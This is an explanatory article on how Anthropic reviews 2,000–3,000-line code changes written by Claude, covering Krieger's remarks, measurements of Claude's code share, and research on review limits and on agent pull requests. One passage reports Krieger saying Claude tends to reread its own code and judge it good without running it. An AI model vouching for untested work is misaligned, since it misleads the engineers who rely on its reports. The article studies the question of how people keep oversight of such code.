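# How Anthropic's engineers review very large code changes written by Claude

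## What did Mike Krieger describe in February 2026?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that take written instructions and produce text, including computer code. Anthropic's engineers also use Claude, and by early 2026 it wrote most of the company's new code. On 3 February 2026, Mike Krieger, who leads a team at Anthropic that builds experimental products, said at a conference that Claude now wrote single code changes of 2,000 or 3,000 lines and was also the harshest critic of those changes.

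Programmers have long tried to keep each change short enough for a colleague to read, so changes of that length go against habit. The path of one small change from an engineer's screen to the public helps explain why programmers prefer short ones.

### How a team changes shared code

Software teams keep a shared copy of their program's code, and engineers usually don't edit it directly. Suppose a theatre's website accepts orders for zero tickets. To fix this, an engineer makes a private copy of the code and adds three lines that reject any order below one. She also writes a test, a short program of perhaps ten lines that tries to order zero tickets and confirms that the site rejects the order.

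She then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring her changes into the shared code. It contains a short explanation and a diff, a line-by-line list of what the change adds and removes. Her diff shows thirteen added lines. Engineers usually measure the size of a pull request by the length of its diff.

Opening the pull request starts automatic checks, called continuous integration (CI), which build the site with the new code and run all the team's tests. If her three lines broke group bookings, an existing test would probably fail and CI would block the change. A colleague also reads the diff, because tests only catch what somebody thought to test for. The colleague might remember that the theatre's phone app has its own order form with the same fault. Once the engineer has fixed that too and the colleague approves, she merges the pull request, which adds her lines to the shared code. Customers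 get them when the team releases a new version of the site, which may be minutes or weeks later. If something goes wrong, the team can undo, or revert, the change.

*The Era of Autonomous Development* (2026), an AI news site's article about Krieger's remarks, puts a typical pull request at 50 to 200 lines but cites no source. If that range is roughly right, one of the changes Krieger described is as long as 10 to 60 typical pull requests.

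### Krieger's job at the time

Krieger co-founded Instagram with Kevin Systrom and joined Anthropic in 2024 as chief product officer. He had left that post three weeks before his talk, though much of the coverage still gave him the title. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Labs* that he was joining Labs, its team for experimental products, and that Ami Vora would lead the product organisation. Field (2026) reported in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* that his new title would be member of technical staff and that he would lead Labs with Ben Mann.

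The mix-up may have started with Cisco, the networking company that hosted the conference. Its session page, *Enterprise & AI*, lists Krieger as "Lead of Anthropic Labs" above a biography that calls him chief product officer, his old title. The biography also wrongly describes him as Instagram's chief executive, which was Systrom's job, and calls him Kevin from about halfway through. Cisco's *Newsroom post-event recap* uses the old title too.

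The difference affects how widely his remarks apply. A chief product officer speaks for a large organisation. Anthropic's product staff had grown to several hundred by the autumn of 2025, according to Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*. Labs, by the same account, works in two-week sprints and consists mostly of former company founders. Its habits may not suit people who maintain a billing system.

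### What he told Jeetu Patel

Krieger's interviewer was Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer. Cisco counted more than 120 senior executives in the room and over 18 million people watching online. The setting was friendly, and Anthropic sells coding tools to companies like those in the audience. Code review was a small part of the conversation. Cisco's summary focuses on Krieger's idea of software as a living system and on using AI to clean up old code in large companies, and it doesn't mention pull requests.

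ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* is the best press account of the coding remarks. It quotes him as saying that for most products at Anthropic "it's effectively 100% just Claude writing". The claim doesn't cover every product, or code that isn't part of a product, such as research code. A few days earlier, Boris Cherny, who heads the team behind Anthropic's coding tool, had said on X that the share for the whole company was "pretty much 100%", as Fortune (2026) reported. A month later, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), he put the company average at something like 80%.

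The Mainstream's *Anthropic moves close to full AI written code* also quotes Krieger as saying, "Claude is being written by Claude." A language model is produced by training on huge amounts of data, and engineers write the software around it, such as the apps, training programs and tools. The article also reports him saying that "Claude products and Claude code" were entirely Claude's work. Claude Code is the name of Anthropic's coding agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal. The name and the general phrase sound the same when spoken, and if Krieger meant the product, he was making a smaller claim than the printed version suggests.

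The same report quotes the phrase "2 to 3,000-line pull requests" and connects changes of that size especially with the Labs team. Krieger worked with that team every day and was in a good position to know how they worked, so the remark is best read as a description of them.

According to ITPro, Krieger said Anthropic could accept so much machine-written code at once because it had "created all the right scaffolds around it to let us trust it". Engineers use "scaffold" loosely for whatever surrounds a model and keeps its work on track, such as tests, tools, standing instructions and automatic checks. In the reports, Krieger doesn't name any specific scaffolds.

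Krieger was more specific later in the first half of 2026, in a podcast interview with Dan Shipper, published as Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*. He said that before Claude opens a pull request, he tells it to prove, first to itself and then to him, that the change works. Otherwise, he said, Claude tends to reread its code and conclude that it looks good. He described his reaction as "You wrote the code. I don't trust you." Claude has to run the feature, and the engineer has to set things up so that it can. On this account, the trust he spoke of in February rests mostly on the checks rather than on Claude's opinion of its own work.

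Krieger also told Patel that Claude was "trained and sort of prompted to be a really good adversarial code reviewer". An adversarial reviewer assumes that something is wrong and looks for it. When Krieger puts up a pull request, Claude points out security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use, and suggests ways to refactor the code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. He called this being a "super tough grader". On the theatre's website, such a reviewer might point out that the new check runs only in the customer's browser, where an attacker can switch it off. It might add that the same rule now appears in two places and would be better in one.

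Krieger mentioned both training and prompting, but finished by saying that it was "just really prompting". Training changes the model itself, while any customer could write a prompt, so his remark suggests that other companies could do much the same. It isn't clear from the published remarks whether an engineer has to act on Claude's criticisms, or whether Claude can block a merge. This matters because the review is a much weaker safeguard if the engineer can ignore it.

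### What the reports added

Several reports claimed more than their quotations supported. *The Era of Autonomous Development* says that Anthropic's staff engineers in general regularly ship changes of 2,000 to 3,000 lines, and doesn't connect this to Labs. It also lists the engineers' new duties, such as managing several copies of Claude to keep them from inventing dependencies (outside software that a program relies on), but no quotation from Krieger supports the list.

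The same article presents as part of the news a remark that Krieger made in an earlier interview, Lenny's Podcast's *Mike Krieger*. He said there that Anthropic had to rebuild its merge queue, the system that lines up approved changes and merges them in order, because so many pull requests were coming in. At the time, he put the share of pull requests generated by Claude Code at over half and probably over 70%. The strain on the queue is evidence that the volume of code had grown, but the remark predates the summit and concerns the number of changes more than their length.

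The Hans India's *As AI Writes Anthropic’s Code, Engineers Redefine Their Role* also widened the claim, to almost all of the company's internal codebase. Krieger was talking about what Claude was writing "right now". A codebase also includes older code that is still in use, and a good part of that can be human work even if Claude writes all the new code.

Singh (2026), in *Claude Writing Claude*, wrote that the long pull requests "are not drafts or experiments" but working code in real products. That may be true of some of them, but Labs exists to build experimental products. Krieger told Every that his team had several times built a whole product, decided that it was too complicated or rested on a wrong assumption, and torn it down to build a second version, usually before launch. Such a rewrite used to take a year and now takes days. Some of the 3,000-line changes he mentioned may have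 been short-lived for this reason, and a mistake does less harm in code that the team throws away next week than in a system that holds customers' data.

The Hans India described engineers who carefully review and validate Claude's output before it goes in. The Mainstream similarly paraphrased Krieger as saying that people remain responsible for oversight and verification. A person plausibly approved each change, but it is less clear how closely that person read it. In the interview with Every, Krieger said that he asks engineers why their code does one thing and not another, and that often the model had made the choice for them. He saves these questions for important changes, such as a redesign of a system's basic parts, and doesn't ask them about most pull requests. By July he was saying openly that he does not review every line, as ShiftMag's *Instagram’s Co-Founder Says He Doesn’t Review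 Every Line of Code Anymore* reported.

### What the remarks leave open

The accounts of the session give the size of the changes but almost no other figures to put it in context. They don't report how many pull requests of 2,000 lines or more the team merged in a week, or what share of the total these were, so readers can't tell whether such changes were rare or routine. They also don't report how long Claude or a person took to review them. Nor is there a figure for how many changes failed, whether because CI blocked them, a reviewer rejected them, or the team had to revert them after the merge. Without a failure figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the scaffolds deserved the trust.

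The line count is ambiguous because a diff also includes tests and files generated by tools. One such file lists the exact version of all the outside software a program uses. It can be thousands of lines long, and people rarely read it. If an engineer moves a block of code from one file to another, the diff can show it twice, once as removed and once as added.

A hypothetical pull request of 2,500 lines might include 1,100 lines of tests and 800 lines generated by a tool. A reviewer would then need to think hard about the remaining 600 lines of new program code, which is three times the top of the ordinary range. If all 2,500 lines were new program code, the total would be more than twelve times the top of that range. Krieger's description fits both cases, but the reviewer's work would be very different in each.

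It is also unclear why the changes were so long. One possibility is that a pull request in Labs often contains a whole feature, which a human programmer would have submitted in several steps. Krieger's remarks to Every suggest this. He said that with a good routine in Claude Code, adding one more option to a product takes about one pull request, and that the team had overbuilt a first version partly because adding things had become so easy. If so, some of the length came from code that the product didn't need.

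### The forecast Krieger referred to

Krieger presented all this as a prediction come true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the prediction, and Krieger told Patel that people had thought it was crazy. Amodei made it on 10 March 2025 in answer to a question about jobs, as transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought the world was three to six months away from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" in which it was writing "essentially all of the code". The first period therefore ended between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

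Amodei expected programmers to still have work at that point. They would specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions, work out how new code fits with code that others had written, and use common sense to judge whether a design was secure. He called these remaining tasks "little islands" and expected AI to take them over eventually. Eleven months later, Krieger described Claude listing security flaws in other people's pull requests and in his own. That is at least a start on the security work, though spotting a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than judging whether the whole design is safe.

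Some coverage changed Amodei's forecast. The Mainstream called the 90% an earlier target that Anthropic had now passed. A company can reach a target by telling its staff to use its product, but Amodei was predicting what would happen, apparently well beyond Anthropic. He never said whose code he meant, but in a discussion of employment across the economy, "the code" most naturally means code in general.

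On that reading, Krieger's figure can't show that the forecast was right. In February 2026, *The Era of Autonomous Development* still put AI's share of code at Microsoft and GitHub at 30 to 40%, mostly from tools that complete a line or a small function for a human programmer. If "the code" means Anthropic's own, Krieger's "effectively 100%" came five weeks before the twelve months were up and fits the forecast well, at least for most of its products. Amodei set a similar limit at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, where he claimed the 90% for most teams at Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

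## How much of Anthropic's code does Claude write?

Krieger's "effectively 100%" is at the top of the range of figures that Anthropic and its staff have given for Claude's share of the company's code. The most carefully defined figure is lower, at more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged in May 2026. By October the company was saying that Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code. These figures cover different bodies of code, and some come from measurement, others from remarks in interviews or on social media.

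### The figures in order of date

Before Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code, according to Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself*. Seven months later, Amodei put the share at "70, 80, 90%", a remark quoted in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, thought this was too high. It estimated that Claude wrote around 50% of merged lines on average and reached 90% on only a minority of teams. Outsiders can't check the estimate because it rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

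In January 2026, Cherny said that Claude Code had written 100% of his recent contributions. He was completing about 250 pull requests a month, according to LeadDev, which adds that some studies put the average at 12. Cherny created Claude Code, so he is not a typical user.

When Anthropic launched its automated reviewer in March, it said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that code output per Anthropic engineer had grown by 200% in a year, which means it had tripled. The announcement doesn't define "output", which could mean lines, pull requests or something else.

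Along with the figure of more than 80% for May, Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, while the main text gives it as 2024. The 2024 baseline is probably right, because lines per engineer stayed flat until the end of that year and then began to climb.

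The tripling announced in March is hard to reconcile with these line counts. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI models can do, gives the quarterly values behind the eightfold figure (Kwa 2026). Lines per person were 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If output had only tripled in the year to the first quarter of 2026, engineers would already have been merging nearly twice the old number of lines in early 2025, when Claude Code had barely come out. It seems more likely that Anthropic was counting an earlier period or a different unit.

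*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, October 2026) says that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Wang presents this as something Anthropic has said before, so the figure may be older than the article.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American law requires for selling shares to the public. The French trade publication LeMagIT headlined its report on the filing *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". The headline doesn't make clear whether "Claude's code" means the Claude products or everything that Anthropic merges. If it means everything, Claude's share of the company's code had risen by several points since May. Companies can be liable for false statements in such a filing, so they have more reason to check a number there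 than in an interview.

### How Anthropic attributes a line to Claude

According to a note to *When AI builds itself*, the May figure is the share of lines merged to production (the code that Anthropic's live systems run on) that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but they were also counting experimental code and scripts, which are short programs that an engineer might run once, for example to rename a thousand files, and then delete.

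According to the same note, the figure probably understates Claude's share of production code for two reasons. Anthropic's system for attributing code has gaps, so it counts some of Claude's lines as somebody else's. The lines not credited to Claude also include files that other tools generated automatically.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the system recognises Claude's work, and some cases are hard to attribute. If the engineer at the theatre's website asks Claude for a function in a chat window and pastes the answer into her file, the record might well show her as the author. If Claude writes forty lines and she rewrites ten of them, a system could credit Claude with forty lines, thirty or none.

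Judging from Anthropic's two figures, people probably typed much less than the remaining 20%. If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 20% amounts to 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024, when Claude wrote very little of the company's code. Engineers are unlikely to type more code by hand now than they did before they had coding agents, and one employee quoted in the article hadn't written any for about five months. A good part of that 20% must therefore be work by Claude that the system missed, or files from other tools.

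### Where the percentages agree and where they don't

Most of the differences come from which code people count. Krieger was talking about most of Anthropic's products, while the May figure covers the whole company, including the systems that train and run its models. If 40% of merged lines belonged to products where Claude writes 99% of the code, and the attribution system credited Claude with 70% of everything else, the company's total would be about 82% and both statements would be true.

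Including scripts and experiments can change the figure even more. In the autumn of 2025, Redwood Research thought that Claude wrote about 50% of merged lines but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. Amodei called the 90% forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic at Dreamforce, before he limited the claim to certain teams. His original claim fits only the broader count.

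Cherny's two figures for the whole company are harder to reconcile. He said "pretty much 100%" in January and about 80% in March, and the March figure is close to what Anthropic measured in May. Claude's share was rising during those months, so the true figure for merged code in January was probably below 80%. Including scripts and experiments doesn't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic puts that broader share at "90% or more".

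The figures for Claude Code have a similar problem. If Krieger was referring to that product in February, Claude's share of its code fell from 100% to 90% by October, while the models were improving. More likely, he was giving a round number because he rarely saw a colleague type code any more. The May figure is the better guide to merged code across the company because its unit and scope are stated.

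Even a well-measured share can be misleading, as Redwood pointed out, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value, all of which counts towards the total. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day could keep doing so and have Claude add 900 lines of charts and helper programs that she would never have bothered to write herself. Claude's share would be 90%, although it had taken over none of her old work.

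### From 2,500 changes a day to 30,000

Anthropic keeps most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository that many teams share. Claude Code has its own repository. The company merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day into the monorepo in May, and it was merging over 30,000 a day as of September, according to an October engineering post about replacing the software that stores its code (Anthropic, 2026).

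The second number looks like a peak. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced and described the post's chart on his blog (*Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, 2026). By his description, weekday merges rise from around 1,000 in January to about 3,000 by late May, pass 10,000 by the middle of August, and stand at about 17,000 in early September. The highest day is 9 September, with 30,401. Comparing an average for May with the best day in September gives twelvefold growth, whereas using the early September level gives roughly sevenfold, which is still a lot for three or four months.

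The chart counts both pull requests and "change requests" from Antique, Anthropic's new code review system. Change requests first appear in late May and almost entirely replace pull requests by mid-July. If engineers or agents split their work into smaller pieces in the new system, the number of changes would rise faster than the amount of code. The daily totals are also not adjusted for growth in Anthropic's staff.

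Anthropic's systems were under strain. A compressed working copy of the monorepo takes up more than 25 gigabytes, and the automatic checks alone require about 25 million copies of the code a day. Git, the standard tool for storing code, couldn't handle that efficiently, so a team of seven built a replacement called Scion and moved the company to it in five months. Willison guesses that Anthropic's newest and largest models were a key reason for the growth in merges, but his chart marks the models' public release dates, and staff may have had them earlier.

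Other companies have seen a similar surge. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic, or about 14 billion a year.

### What eight times as many lines means

Anthropic wrote that the eightfold growth in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity over quality. It also said it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. That removes one obvious motive for padding, but code can still grow longer without doing more.

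Some of the extra code has clearly been useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which suggests that nobody would have done it otherwise.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams about how much more they got done with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much output as without it. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. People tend to misjudge this. In a 2025 METR study, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they were less used to the tools than Anthropic's staff are.

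Kwa instead calculated how much more research an eightfold rise in code could represent. The calculation divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and writing up results. It assumes coding took up half of working time before AI, and that AI helps only with that half. Under Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic model, the share of time spent on coding becomes an exponent, so the gain in total output is the gain in code raised to the power of one half. The square root of 8 is about 2.8, so eight times the code means about 2.8 times the research.

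That answer hardly changes with how well extra code substitutes for the other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their day coding, so AI must have made them about 23 times faster at coding for them to write eight times as many lines. They would put the time saved into the rest of the job, and total output would rise 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, they will code nearly all day, so a speed-up of about four is enough to produce the same number of lines, and total output rises about threefold.

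These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024. In METR's 2025 study, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although that estimate comes from only ten people. If the same holds at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate for research output falls to about 2 times. Kwa also describes colleagues at METR using AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that maps how a project's tasks depend on one another. After weighing these points, Kwa settles on a gain of around 2.5 times, but notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

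*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study of how extra code turns into finished software, covers programmers beyond Anthropic. It tracked more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and which AI tools they used. It compared programmers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't, before and after the change. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

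The gains shrank at each later stage. Programmers with AI tools started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total use. They attribute the shrinking gains to the steps people still have to do, which limit how much faster coding helps.

The gap is even wider when measured in lines of code. Quartz (2026) reported that the latest tools led to 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. That is 8.4 times as many lines, almost the same multiple that Anthropic reported for its engineers. An eightfold rise in lines can therefore come with only a small rise in finished software.

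Anthropic's engineers may do better than the average programmer on GitHub, since they have earlier access to the models and have rebuilt their systems around them. Releases are also a crude measure, because a single release can contain one fix or fifty. Much of Anthropic's code trains models or runs experiments, and a count of releases would miss the value of that code.

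## Why is a change of 2,000 lines or more hard for a person to review?

Review is one of the steps that people still do. The usual advice, based on a 2006 study, is to review at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, and no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, a 2,500-line change takes more than six hours. Few people can concentrate on code for that long, and research from 2026 suggests that reviewers who get more code than they can handle approve more of it without comment.

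### Where the 400-line limit comes from

SmartBear, which sells code review software, ran the 2006 study at Cisco for ten months with 50 developers who worked on a conferencing product. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which is SmartBear's own summary, colleagues reviewed every change before it went into the shared code. SmartBear's software recorded how many lines each of the 2,500 reviews covered, how long people spent and how many defects they reported. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's that the developers were working on production code and held no review meetings. The reviews were therefore fairly similar to today's pull request reviews.

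SmartBear judged the reviews by defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines. Density fell sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines, so SmartBear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. On his blog, the programmer Mike Conley quotes SmartBear's finding that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, while density was below average in 87% of cases when they read more than 450. SmartBear thought that anyone who got through more than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code.

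SmartBear also advised people to stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes. The summary contains less evidence for this limit. SmartBear based it partly on arithmetic, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour, and partly on the general observation that concentration fades after that time.

Defect density is a flawed measure because it counts only the defects that reviewers found, and nobody knows how many they missed. Long changes may also contain more repetitive code, with fewer defects per line, in which case density would fall with length even if people read every line with the same care. The summary's totals are also odd, because 3.2 million lines across 2,500 reviews is an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few reviews were enormous or the count includes unchanged code. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact limits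 of 200 and 400 lines are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests.

More recent support for the limits is weak. Duerschmid's textbook page *Modern Code Review* cites a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66% to 75% of the defects reviewers found were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. That share means little unless we know how many of the pull requests were that long.

Google's engineers keep their changes much shorter than SmartBear's limit. For a paper also called *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues interviewed 12 people at Google, surveyed 44 and analysed the records of 9 million reviewed changes. According to University of Waterloo slides on the paper, the median change was about 24 lines, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Half of all changes were approved within four hours, usually by one person. Google advises its engineers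 that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large, though it leaves the decision to the reviewer. These figures describe Google's practice, and Google didn't test whether longer changes would have had worse reviews. Krieger's team was far from that practice, since a 2,500-line change is about a hundred times as long as Google's median.

### Six hours of reading

At 400 lines an hour, a 2,500-line change takes six and a quarter hours to review. Changes in the range that Krieger mentioned, 2,000 to 3,000 lines, take five to seven and a half hours. A reviewer working in one-hour sittings needs seven of them for the 2,500-line change, or five if each lasts 90 minutes. With other work to do, the review could easily take most of a week.

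The same figures can be used to check roughly whether somebody has read a change. SmartBear suspected that people reviewing 1,000 lines an hour weren't looking at the code. Even at that speed, 2,500 lines take two and a half hours, so a colleague who approves a change of that size an hour after opening it has almost certainly skipped a large part of it.

Skipping some lines may be reasonable, depending on what they are. The hypothetical pull request described earlier had 1,100 lines of tests, 800 tool-generated lines and 600 lines of new program code. Reading everything except the generated lines takes four and a quarter hours. Reading only the program code takes an hour and a half, which just fits into one long sitting, but the reviewer then has to trust tests she hasn't read.

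SmartBear's speeds are for people reading code written by other people, and they may not apply to code written by Claude. Consistent layout and plenty of comments could make Claude's code quicker to read. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research that found AI-written code to be wordier, which would give reviewers more to read for the same function.

Reading time matters more when long changes are frequent. If two engineers each submit one 2,500-line change a day and review each other's work properly, they both spend more than six hours a day reading. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents have reversed this because they can write a thousand lines faster than a person can read a paragraph.

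### What gets lost in a long diff

The reviewer also has to remember code she read hours earlier. Suppose the theatre adds reserved seating to its website in one 2,500-line pull request. Near the top of the diff, new code holds a seat for ten minutes after a customer adds it to her basket. About 1,800 lines further down, the code for group bookings works only if a seat stays held until the customer pays. Each part looks sensible, but a teacher who takes twelve minutes to enter the names of her class may find that somebody else has bought half the seats. To notice this, the reviewer has to remember the ten-minute limit when she reaches the group bookings, after four and a half more hours of reading and perhaps on another day.

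The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of lines. If each function is 20 lines long, a 100-line change contains 5 functions, which form 10 pairs that could conflict. A 2,500-line change is 25 times as long, but its 125 functions form 7,750 pairs, which is 775 times as many. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to work out which ones are related.

A diff gives reviewers little help in seeing how the parts of a large change relate. It usually lists files by name, so related parts can end up far apart, and it shows only the changed lines and a few lines around them. A programmer who blogs at Public Object (2023) loses track, beyond a certain size, of how the edits relate to the purpose of the pull request, and prefers changes of fewer than 100 lines, excluding tests. Krieger has also said that a 2,000-line change is hard to picture. The blog also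 separates changes that add something new, such as an extra screen, from harder ones that alter something many screens already use. By that standard, 2,500 lines for a new product may be easier to review than 500 lines that rework how an existing one takes payments.

Reviewers who lose the overall picture tend to skim. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, compared the length of 2 million pull requests at 102 companies with the number of comments on them. If people read long changes as carefully as short ones, a change ten times as long should get roughly ten times as many comments. Jellyfish found that longer pull requests didn't get more comments and seemed to get fewer. Generated files probably explain some of this, since nobody comments on them.

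Code from an agent is even harder to review. When a person writes a change, the reviewer can ask her why she chose one approach over another. An agent often works through such choices too, but Osmani notes that its reasoning rarely ends up in the pull request, so the reviewer has to guess at it. He quotes a developer who described reviewing an agent's pull request as being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that such code often looks clean and passes its tests, which makes it easy to approve.

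Osmani suggests having the agent write down what it was trying to do and which options it rejected. In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, programmers had added explanatory notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear considered two explanations. The programmers might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what was mentioned in them. After reading 300 of these reviews, SmartBear favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. If Claude writes both the code and the notes, though, the engineer doesn't check her own work by writing them, and some of the benefit may disappear.

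### When it helps to split a change

The theatre's engineer could divide the seating project into ten pull requests of about 250 lines each. One would add a table of seats to the database, another would add the ten-minute hold, and another would add group bookings. The last would switch on a feature flag, which lets the team show new code to chosen users without a new release.

The ten parts still take more than six hours to read, but each takes less than 40 minutes, so the reviewer can give it her full attention. If she thinks a ten-minute hold is too short, she can say so before the engineer builds anything on top of it. CI tests every part separately, and the team can revert one without losing the others. The conflict with group bookings is also easier to spot if she reviewed only the hold the day before, but this requires the same person to read both parts. If ten colleagues review one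 pull request each, they might all miss the conflict.

Splitting a large change used to take the author a lot of work. An agent can now do most of it, and Osmani recommends telling agents to keep their changes small from the start.

Some changes are hard to split into smaller ones. In a guide to small pull requests, Google gives the example of changing the type of data that a widely used function accepts. All code that calls the function has to change too, which can involve dozens of files, and the program may not run if the engineer changes only half of them.

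Splitting doesn't help much with mechanical edits. If an engineer renames a function in 3,000 places, a colleague could spend seven and a half hours reading the same edit over and over. She would do better to read the script that made the edits, look at a sample of the results and let CI find any place the script missed. Similarly, a reviewer can check a generated file by running the tool again and comparing its output with the file in the pull request.

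Migrations, such as moving a program from one database to another, are harder to review because most of the edits are routine but a few need thought. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* says the company long ago stopped making sweeping changes to its codebase in one go. It asks how an engineer would test such a change, how many people would have to review it and whether anyone could undo it. Google's guide says a pull request that can't be small can still have a single purpose. The worst case is probably a mixture, such as 2,400 lines of renaming with 100 lines of new payment code in the middle.

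### How people review agents' pull requests

Much of the research on this question uses AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests that identifies which ones agents wrote. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the pull requests that did have a recorded review. People visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

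Maintainers may have read some of the rest, since they can merge a change without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. Within the same projects, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. Visible human participation was almost equal, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. On this evidence, open-source maintainers discuss agents' work about as rarely as they discuss each other's.

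However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people are evaluating the agents' code.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at pull requests that people had written with AI and also found that most closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members did. Ideally, their changes would get more scrutiny, because these contributors are less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood how the project works.

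Findings like these can depend heavily on which projects and agents the researchers include. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that papers using AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about whether agents' changes are longer than people's, how often maintainers accept them and how much effort they take to review.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most work to review. They defined high effort as the top 20% by number of reviews and comments. Their model used only what is known when the agent opens the pull request, such as the number of lines, the types of file and the length of the description. Given one high-effort pull request and one that was not, the model ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. Ranking them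 by number of lines alone was correct 93% of the time.

In projects the model hadn't seen before, it was right 83% of the time, while predictions based on length alone fell to 65% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%. So a long change is a warning sign, though how long is too long seems to vary by project. The measure also misses the case that matters most here, because it counts a pull request as low effort if a maintainer approves 3,000 lines without comment.

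Dao and colleagues found that 28% of the pull requests were merged within a minute. That is too little time to review much code, so the maintainers must have read it beforehand or not at all. Almost all of these pull requests came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share for Claude was 3%, though the sample included only 523 of its pull requests.

A light review would matter less if agents' code needed no more checking than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects up to November 2025. Most differences were small, and the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the people's, or less so. But the comparison leaves out the pull requests that maintainers turned down, which made up 23% of the agents'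 pull requests in the larger set from which the sample came.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell by 22%. The study covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in AIDev. The approval rates are low because most reviews only leave comments, without approving the change or asking for corrections.

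The approval and comment figures come from different comparisons. For approvals, Yu and colleagues compared the early and late halves of each person's reviews. For comments, they compared the first tenth of people's reviews with the last tenth, and the average fell from 1.01 comments per review to 0.79. Between those tenths, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, a much larger increase than between the halves.

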